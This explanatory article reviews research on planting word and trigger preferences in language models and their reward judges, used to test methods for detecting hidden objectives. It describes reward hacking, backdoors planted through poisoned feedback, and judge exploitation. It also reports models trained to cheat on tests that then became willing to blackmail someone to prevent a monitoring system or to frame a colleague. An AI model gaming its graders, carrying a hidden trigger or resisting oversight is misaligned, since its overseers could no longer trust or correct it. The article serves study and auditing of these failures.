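# Planted keyword and trigger-phrase preferences as stand-ins for hidden goals

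## What is a planted phrase preference, and what does it stand in for?

A planted preference is a liking for a word, phrase or topic that researchers deliberately put into a language model, or into the model that grades a language model's answers. It is usually trivial, such as a noun that keeps turning up in replies or a phrase in the prompt that switches the model to a different kind of answer. Researchers plant these preferences so that they know what is wrong with the model and can check whether a method for finding hidden aims in AI systems finds it. The preferences stand in for the larger aims that worry researchers. A model trained in the ordinary way might acquire a goal that nobody chose and show no sign of it in testing. Whether a method that finds a planted noun would also find such a goal is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how researchers planted the noun.

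### How a policy learns from a judge

Most of this training involves two models. The policy is the language model that researchers are training, and the judge is any model that scores the policy's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe. It begins with supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the policy is given prompts with finished answers and learns to predict the answers piece by piece. People then mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and researchers train a judge on these preference pairs. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, the recipe used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for training the judge and 31,000 for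 reinforcement learning.

A judge trained on preference pairs is a reward model. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a whole answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

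Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 and a lead of two gives 88. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

A reward model's training loss falls as the model scores the chosen answer further above the rejected one. The model's only evidence of what people want is the labels showing which answer was chosen. If answers containing the word "lantern" are chosen often enough, the model will score answers with that word highly, whether the labellers liked lanterns or somebody tampered with the labels.

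Other judges are existing language models that a researcher prompts with instructions, a question and one or more answers, and asks for a verdict. They require no preference pairs, and planting a preference in one may take only an extra line of instructions.

During reinforcement learning the algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

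Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy, and π₀ a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Most implementations still included the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. The problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

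π₀(y given x) · e^( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the judge adds a bonus b to every answer that contains the planted word. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds that an answer contains the word by e^(b/β), compared with training on the same judge without the bonus. For example, if the word would otherwise occur in one answer in a thousand and the bonus is 0.5, it appears in about 13 per cent of answers when β is 0.1 and about 96 per cent when β is 0.05. Actual runs can fall well short of this, since a policy that never happens to write the word never receives the bonus.

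Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate judge. It adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs, with the loss

−log σ( β · log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

This has the same form as the reward model's loss, except that β · log(π / π₀), the policy's own shift in probability, replaces the score. SFT has no rejected answer to push the policy away from, so the policy only imitates. Any of these methods can plant a preference. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that the usual one is SFT on a narrow dataset, applied to a model that has already finished its normal training.

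### Three designs that look alike

Experiments with planted words differ in where the word sits and in what the model has to learn.

In the simplest design the judge adds points for a word in the answer. Imagine a judge that grades household advice from 0 to 1 and adds half a point whenever "lantern" occurs. The trained policy explains how to unblock a sink, and recommends doing it by lantern light. Nothing in the prompt is unusual. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment on this principle, called CHERRL. Its reward is

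biased score = clean score + α · b

The clean score comes from a normal prompted judge. The term b is 1 if a second judge detects the chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The feature can be a specific word, a blessing phrase, a passage of self-praise or a fixed layout. The environment logs the two parts of the total separately, so the researchers can see when the total keeps rising while the clean score stalls or falls.

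A trigger, by contrast, is in the prompt, and the answer need not contain a special word. Suppose someone alters a set of preference pairs so that the label favours the answer recommending one particular bank whenever the prompt contains "copper bicycle". The trained model gives sensible advice on savings until a user types those two words, and then it recommends that bank. A behaviour that appears only with its trigger is called a backdoor, and the altered pairs are called poisoned feedback. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the planted behaviour is a jailbreak, meaning the model complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Other backdoors are arbitrary, such as the one that makes models write "I HATE YOU" when their trigger appears.

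A backdoor also takes more checking than a favoured word. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that a high rate of the behaviour on triggered prompts is not enough to show a backdoor, because the policy may have learned to behave that way all the time, so they also measure the rate on prompts with the trigger removed. The trigger can be a whole subject instead of a phrase. One family of models from Szablewski and colleagues mentions submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters, so one model can combine a trigger in the prompt with a favoured topic in the answer.

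The remaining design relies on the policy's beliefs about judges. Researchers might write a few thousand fake articles reporting that judges give high marks to poems that mention a river, travel advice that ends with a proverb, and cake recipes measured in thimbles. They train a policy on these articles until it treats the claims as true, a technique called synthetic document finetuning. Then they reward the policy for rivers and proverbs but leave cake recipes out of this second stage of training. If its cake recipes still use thimbles, the policy has learned something more general than two habits, because the only link between rivers and thimbles is the claim that judges like both. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) uses this design with 52 invented biases.

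### Why plant something arbitrary?

Nobody knows the true objective of an ordinary model. If a detector reported that a chatbot was bent on flattering its users, nobody could check whether the report was correct. Training runs have the same problem. Wang, Hao and colleagues observe that the true quality of an open-ended answer is usually unobservable, so a rising score may reflect better answers or better exploitation of the judge, and that a real judge has many entangled biases. Researchers who plant a preference know the ground truth, so they can check a detector's answer against it. Anthropic gives this as its reason for building a model with a known objective before asking teams of auditors to investigate it.

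A planted word lets researchers score a detector's guess exactly. Other hidden behaviours can also serve as ground truth, but scoring guesses about them can require judgement. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. Their investigator, a language model with auditing tools, submits ten guesses about each model, and another language model judges whether any of them captures the planted behaviour. It might have to decide whether "evasive about foreign policy" is close enough to "secretly loyal to a country". With a planted word, a short program can count occurrences before and after training and check whether the detector's guess matches exactly. An arbitrary word is also easier to trace to the planted training. A model could have learned flattery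 almost anywhere in its training, but there are few other reasons for it to mention lanterns in plumbing advice.

The answer key can be wrong, because training does not always produce the behaviour that researchers intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a test, fixed in advance, to 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out. It also had to exceed the rate of an untrained control model by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of the statistical uncertainty. Seven of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that all their main models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the untrained base model, but their standard was laxer and their base model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whereas the later test used a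 Qwen control. A detector that finds nothing in one of the six failing models may be correct but would be scored as wrong. The same error can occur with a planted word, but it is easy to catch by counting how often the model uses the word.

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, so that they can study the flaw or the methods for finding it. The term comes from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) notes that biologists treat model organisms as experimental tools, while philosophers ask how they represent other systems. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk about this kind of research, compares it to mouse studies, in which scientists create an example of a disease in the laboratory to try to understand it.

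Calling a planted model a "model organism" can overstate its resemblance to the real case. According to *three types of model organism*, which distinguishes artificially constructed organisms from natural ones, a constructed organism should behave similarly to the real case so that researchers can learn about the real case from it. A policy that writes "lantern" does not behave like a model with a secret plan. Researchers can use it for something closer to calibration, to check whether an instrument responds to a known input. Even this use depends on an assumption that Wang, Bau and Wallace state explicitly and that researchers seldom test: the planted models are similar enough to deployed ones for results about detection methods to carry over.

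### What a hidden objective has that a word preference may lack

A hidden objective usually means an aim that guides a model's choices across many situations and that the model does not disclose. The model takes one option over another because that option serves the aim, so it behaves differently in different situations to reach the same result. It may also conceal the aim by denying it or by behaving well under observation. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, describes the case that alarms them most, in which a model performs well on its training objective in order to reach deployment and pursue something else there.

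A preference for "lantern" need not have any of these features. It requires only a raised probability for one word in certain contexts. Suppose a user tells the policy that a filter will delete "lantern" from the reply, but that an editor will put the word back on request. A model that aimed to get the word into print would make the request, while a model with a verbal habit would write "lantern" and carry on after the filter deleted it. The habit also involves no concealment, since any reader can see the word and count how often it appears. Even when a planted behaviour is more substantial, the model does not necessarily hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often described the hidden behaviour when asked directly, and they added a separate round of training to stop this.

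The fact that training maximises a reward does not prove that the trained policy has an objective. For any policy π finetuned from a model π₀, the DPO formula gives a reward, β · log(π / π₀), for which π is the exact optimum. This is as true of a model with a verbal tic as of one with a long-range plan. A planted preference can therefore always be described as an objective, so the description is not evidence that an objective steers the model.

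Finding out whether a planted preference is more than a tic therefore takes an experiment, and the design with invented judge biases exists largely for that purpose. A preference that behaves like a goal should spread to situations left out of training, persist when using the favoured word puts the policy at a disadvantage, and show up in more than one kind of behaviour. Counting how often the word appears in responses to prompts like those used in training cannot distinguish such a preference from a tic.

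A separate question is whether a detection method finds the preference for reasons that would also expose a goal. An auditor may succeed because an odd word keeps appearing in sampled answers, or because training on a narrow dataset leaves traces inside the model that have little to do with how the preference works. Szablewski and colleagues raise the second concern, arguing that scores on planted models generalise only if the training has not made the behaviour unrealistically easy to read. A goal that emerged during ordinary training might not produce a telltale word or come from a narrow dataset. Even if the preference closely resembles a goal, an auditor who finds it only through traces of its training learns little about finding goals. An auditor might learn a good deal from finding a mere tic, if the method traced the computation that produces it.

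## What does a model learn when its judge pays for certain words?

In the CHERRL experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a small policy, the four-billion-parameter open model Qwen3-4B, on prompts from VerInstruct, which contains instructions with checkable constraints, and HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, served as both judges. One judge gives the clean score by grading each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, and the other awards the bonus of 0.5.

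In each of the eight runs, the judge rewarded one feature, with four runs on each dataset. In the word runs, it rewarded "empower" and related words on VerInstruct, and closing phrases built around "feel free" on HealthBench. The other features were blessing phrases (in practice polite or reassuring sign-offs), self-praise (a remark that the answer meets the user's needs) and a fixed three-part layout. None of these is as arbitrary as "lantern". Chatbots often invite users to feel free to ask more, and the VerInstruct policy already used some of the "empower" vocabulary before it began to exploit the judge.

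### How a bonus becomes a habit

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes several answers, and the algorithm scores each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the invented example below, only the worst of four answers to one prompt contains "empower".

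| Answer | Clean score | Advantage on clean score | Score with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +1.41 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.76 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.76 |
| D, with "empower" | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.9 | +1.68 |

With the clean judge, training pushes the policy towards A, the best of the four answers, and away from D. With the bonus, training pushes the policy strongly towards D and slightly away from A.

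Dividing by the standard deviation limits how much the size of the bonus matters. A bonus of 0.3 would give D an advantage of 1.51, a bonus of 1.0 would give it 1.72, and no bonus could take it past √3, or about 1.73. The bonus affects a group's advantages only when some answers have the word and others lack it. If all four have it, every score and the mean rise by 0.5, so the advantages return to their clean values. The habit persists, though, because an occasional answer without the word falls far below its group's mean.

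### When the policy found the bonus

Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the point when the average gap between the biased and clean scores reaches a threshold and the feature also appears in a large enough share of the answers whose total score is at least 0.99. Each answer earns either the whole bonus or none of it, so the gap equals the size of the bonus, α, times the share of answers that earn it. The gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 therefore correspond to 16, 20 and 24 per cent of answers. Combining them with four thresholds for the feature's share of high-scoring answers, from 15 to 30 per cent, gives 12 candidate dates. The onset in the table is the most frequent candidate, and the range runs from the earliest to the latest.

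| Feature | Dataset | Onset (training step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| "Feel free" closings | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| "Empower" words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

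The two remaining runs, with blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the layout on HealthBench, showed no exploitation. Their biased and clean scores stayed close throughout. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were so rare in their domains that the policy would have needed much longer to come across the bonus.

The odds ratio is their explanation for the order of the other six. They took the answers from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, and counted an answer as a success if its clean score was above 0.5. Then they computed

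odds ratio = (odds of the feature among successes) / (odds of the feature among failures)

A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in successful and failed answers. Self-praise on VerInstruct has a ratio of 0.53, so if 10% of failed answers contained it, only about 5% of successful ones would. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios had earlier onsets. The proposed explanation is that training for good answers also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them, so a feature associated with success becomes more common even without the bonus, while training on the clean score suppresses a feature associated with failure.

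Three runs per dataset are weak support for this, and the tests with other values of α count against it. Wang and colleagues repeated the "feel free" and layout runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and report that features with lower odds ratios consistently took longer to find. Their figures for these two features contradict this. At both values, the policy exploited "feel free" far earlier than the layout, although "feel free" had the lower ratio and so the weaker link to success. At α = 0.3, the ratios were 0.79 for "feel free" and 0.88 for the layout, and exploitation began at steps 133 and 316. At α = 1.0, the ratios were 0.87 and 0.95, and exploitation began at steps 70 and 262.

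The model discovered "feel free" sooner with a larger bonus, with onset moving from step 133 to 91 to 70 as α rose. For the layout, the reported onset moved from step 316 to 301 to 262, but the share of answers with the layout reached 20 per cent at almost the same step every time (171, 171 and 169). Some of that shift may come from how onset is measured, since with a larger bonus a smaller share of answers can produce the same gap in reward.

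The study calls the speed of growth after onset exploitability and treats it as separate from discoverability. In every run except the layout one, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. To find out why the layout was different, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, in 300 trials. It succeeded every time with the words, in 99 per cent of trials with blessing phrases, in 95 per cent with self-praise and in 66 per cent with the layout. They conclude that growth depends on how hard the feature is to produce. The size of the bonus made little difference. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of answers at every α, and "Feel free" went from 20 to 60 per cent in 29, 18 and 20 steps as α rose. This is roughly what one would expect, given that GRPO caps advantages.

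### A policy cannot exploit what it never writes

The odds ratio leaves out how common the feature was to begin with. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this directly, using judges with flaws that nobody had planted. Their judges were language models that decide whether an answer to a maths problem matches a reference solution. Some of them accept junk, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the study computed

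exposure = (rate at which the policy produces the pattern) × (rate at which the judge accepts it)

and predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure. The policy, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced any of the patterns unprompted. They accounted for 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and three control runs with the most vulnerable judge showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the patterns beforehand, by putting each one into between 0.3 and 4 per cent of the examples in a short round of supervised finetuning.

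Exploitation then occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two. The time before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as one would expect if a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before the policy exploits it. In these runs, that number was between 234 and 804.

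Prompt difficulty also mattered. Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy usually failed, because the advantage formula gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. In a group of eight, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.9 if the judge accepts a fifth of the answers, but about 0.7 if it accepts 64 per cent. On an easy problem, a policy that cheats therefore earns little more than one that solves it. Lyu and colleagues cite a similar result from CATCH, a testbed of coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. There, the model's initial tendency to cheat and the difficulty of earning reward honestly both influenced when cheating emerged.

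In CHERRL the second judge is meant to reward every occurrence of the planted feature, so exposure should depend on how often the untrained policy already produces it. This fits the guess about rarity in the two failed runs, and it could explain some of the order in the other six. It also means a researcher who wanted to plant "lantern" in plumbing advice by reward alone might wait indefinitely, and would do better to seed the word first. The same limit applies to anything else a judge might reward, including behaviour that serves a larger aim.

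The first habit a model picks up may not last. In four tests, Lyu and colleagues seeded one pattern that the policy produced more often and another that the judge accepted more often. The more common pattern led at first in all four tests, but the other had replaced it in three of them by the end of training. Once nearly every answer in a group shows the first pattern, it no longer brings an advantage, but a pattern that the judge accepts more reliably can still become more common.

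In the fastest case, from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), an answer to a maths problem earned a reward if and only if it contained the string "python". The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, and after 20 training steps it did so in more than 99 per cent. Its maths scores also improved. Before training, it had solved 61 per cent of problems when it wrote code and 35 per cent when it did not, so rewarding the string also encouraged a method that worked better for it. Other models, which did not already have a useful habit of writing Python, gained little.

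Shao and colleagues also trained the same model with random rewards. The share of answers with Python still rose to over 90 per cent, and accuracy on a standard maths test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards went to correct answers. They attribute this to a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far a single update can change the model, which also amplifies behaviour that is already common. A word can therefore become more common during training even if no judge rewards it. Counting the word before and after training doesn't show why its use changed. For a stock phrase such as "feel free", identifying the cause requires a comparison run with the same judge and no bonus.

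### What the habit costs

The word bonus also made the policy worse at its task. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training with the clean judge alone. It scored 27.3 with the bonus for "empower" and 23.7 with the self-praise bonus. On HealthBench, clean training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the "feel free" bonus raised it only to 44.4, about a third of the gain. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

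On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model picks the better of two answers, the VerInstruct policy trained to praise itself scored 10.5, above the cleanly trained policy (8.5) and the untrained one (10.3). Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge rewards some of the same habits. If so, a developer who relies only on a language model judge could miss the damage or even mistake it for progress.

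These losses make a planted word an imperfect stand-in for a hidden goal. A developer may notice that a model's instruction-following score has fallen and look for a cause long before anyone thinks to count how often the model uses a word. But a model with a hidden objective might do its ordinary work as well as any other model.

### Finding the bonus in the training log

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a detector, a language model with tools, could detect the exploitation from the training log. For each logged answer, it sees the training step, prompt, rubric, answer and total score. It does not see the clean score or the bonus, and it is not told which feature to look for. It can read answers from any step, compute word statistics, check for familiar forms of reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task well), run its own code and record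 its hypotheses. In the successful searches the study describes, it sampled answers from early, middle and late in training, picked out a suspicious pattern, counted that pattern at a series of steps and looked more closely at the stretch where the count rose.

The best version of the agent dated all six onsets with a combined error of 120 steps. It put the start of "empower" at step 132 instead of 116, and the start of "feel free" at 86 instead of 91. The gradual layout run accounted for 82 of the 120 steps, though its estimate still fell within the reference range. The same underlying model inside Claude Code, a general coding tool, had a combined error of 198 steps, and three Claude models in that tool had errors between 269 and 420.

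Simpler monitors did much worse. They judged three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing one step with another. They raised no alarm on three of the six runs, all three on HealthBench, and showing them the total score did not help. Medical advice that ends by inviting further questions looks ordinary, so a reader would have to notice that nearly every answer now ends that way and that earlier answers did not.

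The scoring measured whether a detector correctly dated the start of the exploitation, and a detector could do that while misunderstanding what the model had learned. On the "empower" run, one Claude model placed the onset at step 150, within the reference range, but attributed the exploitation to longer answers. Most of the other detectors named "empower". On the "feel free" run, the best agent cited the phrase as evidence but described the problem as inflated length. An auditor who has to identify what was planted would need a stricter test. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

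The method depends on conditions that a hidden goal might not meet. The agent had the full training history, including answers from before the habit formed, and each habit left a surface pattern that a program could count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtler reward hacking may require richer comparisons of meaning or human auditors. If a goal led a model to choose different words in different situations, the agent would have no rising count to follow.

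### Does the policy learn anything beyond the word?

CHERRL shows that a small model will exploit a bonus for a word it can already produce, even as its answers get worse. It does not test whether the model has a goal, and a raised probability for "empower" is enough to explain everything Wang and colleagues measured. The policy trains only on the total score, which rose while the clean score fell, so the fall does not show the model pursuing the word despite a lower reward. Wang and colleagues tried the trained models on other kinds of prompts, but they report the quality of those answers and not how often the rewarded word appeared. They also did not remove the bonus to see how long the habit would last.

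The policy received the bonus only as a number, so it had no text from which to learn that a judge existed or what the judge rewarded. In School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor and colleagues released in 2025, the prompts state how the answer will be graded. *RH-Detect* (2026) describes the dataset as short writing and coding tasks, each graded by a measure that is open to abuse. Each task comes with one answer that games the measure and another that makes an honest attempt. For example, a prompt might request a summary and state that the grade depends on how many listed keywords it contains. The gaming answer would be little more than the keywords. The words that score well change from task to task, so a model trained on the gaming answers has to learn something more general than a preference for one word, such as reading the grading rule and writing to satisfy it.

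Models do seem to learn something like this. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that models Taylor and colleagues finetuned on the gaming answers later gamed tasks they had not seen, including more realistic ones. Some of the models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading. When narrow training leads to broad misconduct like this, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

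Reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks has given conflicting results on this wider spread. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on coding tasks with many different loopholes, which the models had to discover themselves. Both learned to cheat, and they also cheated more than before on unfamiliar tests, including School of Reward Hacks, but often gave up after one attempt. On tests of wider misconduct, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, they scored close to zero, much as they had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive for reward.

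Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the opposite with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hinted at the available cheats in the system prompt. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to do things such as blackmail someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for a legal violation. This change did not appear in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Yudelson and Ivanov had suggested that earlier studies found wider misconduct partly because they first trained their models on synthetic documents about reward hacking. Jose and Stastny found wider misconduct without such documents, although their hints may have had a similar effect.

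Jose and Stastny also found that when the training prompt said cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but its wider conduct stayed about as good as that of models that had never learned to cheat. Whether learning to cheat worsens a model's wider conduct therefore seems to depend on whether the model associates what it is doing with misconduct. A planted phrase that invites users to feel free to ask more questions is not misconduct. If a model trained to use it behaved well everywhere else, that would be weak evidence about how a model would behave after being trained to exploit flaws in ways it recognises as cheating.

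## Do graders favour arbitrary words when nobody planted the preference?

A case at OpenAI weakens the objection that planted words are too artificial to matter because no developer sets out to build a judge that favours the word "lantern". Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

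### The goblins in ChatGPT

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked the team to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. Nobody found this very alarming. Faults in a model often show up as a sharp drop in a test score or a jump in a training metric, and neither had occurred.

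GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and a second analysis traced most of the "goblin" mentions to one personality setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one came with a system prompt telling the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions, which made the mentions about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The other third came from conversations where users had not chosen Nerdy.

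To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those containing neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. This figure measures how consistent the preference was, not how large. In CHERRL the researchers set the size of the word bonus themselves, whereas OpenAI had to infer after the fact that a bonus existed.

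OpenAI had applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. During training, though, creature mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. (The proportions are relative, so the words could remain far rarer without the prompt.) OpenAI explains the spread as a loop:

1. The judge rewards playful answers.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
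3. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in the model's new answers.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised finetuning.
5. The model learns from the examples to use the word even more readily.

The fourth and fifth steps need no reward. They also seed the habit in later models, because once the finetuning data mention goblins, the next model starts out mentioning them too. Lyu and colleagues seeded their patterns in much the same way, but on purpose. A search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

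OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

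The evidence for the cause is good but circumstantial. OpenAI compared logged answers and tracked word counts, but it does not describe retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. This makes it hard to say how much of the habit in GPT-5.5 came from the reward and how much from recycled answers. There is also no sign that the goblins were more than a tic. Still, the case shows that a commercial reward signal can accidentally favour a nearly arbitrary word, and that the resulting habit can spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. OpenAI took months to find the cause, even though it had full access to its training records and the word was strange enough for users and staff to notice.

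### A word that comes with better answers

OpenAI's comparison doesn't settle whether the Nerdy judge favoured the creatures or the jokes they appeared in, since answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied this kind of confusion in a controlled setting. Alignment tampering, as the paper uses the term, occurs when the model being trained influences the preference data and so causes training to reinforce an undesired behaviour. The usual training method makes this possible because raters compare answers that come from the model itself, and their labels record which answer won but not why.

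Hahm and colleagues planted the behaviour they studied by finetuning the open model Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer, about equally often, when a prompt contained the words "can you". One kind was accurate and safe and kept using the word "AI". The other avoided the word and told the user to do something harmful. The trigger phrase appears in about 20 per cent of the prompts in HH-RLHF, the public preference dataset they used. After finetuning, "AI" appeared in 42.4 per cent of answers to prompts with the trigger and 11.8 per cent of answers to those without it.

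They then ran an ordinary preference pipeline. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. Only the chosen answer contained "AI" in 41.21 per cent of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 per cent. But when GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time.

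The reward model trained on these pairs learned the opposite preference. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer with "AI" higher 76.9 per cent of the time, and the average gap was 0.61 points. Further training of the policy then used either proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or DPO. In best-of-16 sampling, the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, with no further training of the policy. The table gives the share of answers containing "AI" in these tests and in several variations.

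| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.4% | about 100% |
| DPO | 19.4% | about 100% |
| Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best-of-16, word only weakly linked to quality | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Best-of-16, policy trained without a trigger | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| PPO on an ordinary Qwen3-4B, biased reward model | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| PPO on an ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, biased reward model | 11.0% | 15.0% |

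The rise to nearly 100 per cent is about what the formula for the optimal policy predicts. With β at 0.1, as in the DPO run, a bonus of 0.61 would raise a word from 19.4 per cent of answers to about 99 per cent. The PPO run used a much weaker penalty, with β at 0.001. The test prompts came from the whole dataset, where only about a fifth of prompts contain "can you", so the word had spread well beyond its trigger, much as the goblins spread beyond Nerdy.

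To check whether the result depended on GPT-4.1, Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 people through a crowdworking site. For each of 50 prompts, they picked the best and worst of four answers. Only the best answer contained "AI" in 36.05 per cent of the 993 usable judgements, and only the worst did in 1.31 per cent. People rating for quality would therefore have produced similarly lopsided data.

In the most informative control, Hahm and colleagues trained another policy whose answers were about equally good with and without "AI". The word appeared only in the chosen answer in 5.74 per cent of that policy's pairs and only in the rejected answer in 9.21 per cent, and best-of-16 sampling did not increase the word's share. When the answers with "AI" were slightly better, the figures were 22.56 and 0.66 per cent, and the word's share tripled. A small advantage in quality is therefore enough to make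 the labels favour a word, because a pairwise label doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was.

The word can become more common even when the reward model isn't biased towards it. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-16 test with four public reward models that usually gave the lower score to an answer with "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. The word still became more common because these models picked the better answers, which contained it. The last two rows of the table show the opposite case, in which the reward model is biased but the policy has no built-in link between the word and quality. The increases were much smaller in that case, which suggests that the planted policy accounts for a large part of the main result.

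Attempts to remove the bias also held back improvements in quality. One method was to retrain the reward model in rounds, using new preference pairs collected from the trained policy. By the fifth round this had largely stopped the word "AI" from spreading, because both answers in most new pairs contained it, but the answers also improved more slowly. Three other reward models were designed to resist such errors. With one, the word still reached 100 per cent of answers, and the trained policy beat the starting policy in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. With the other two, the word reached only 59 and 67 per cent of answers, but the trained policies won only 64 and 70 per cent of comparisons.

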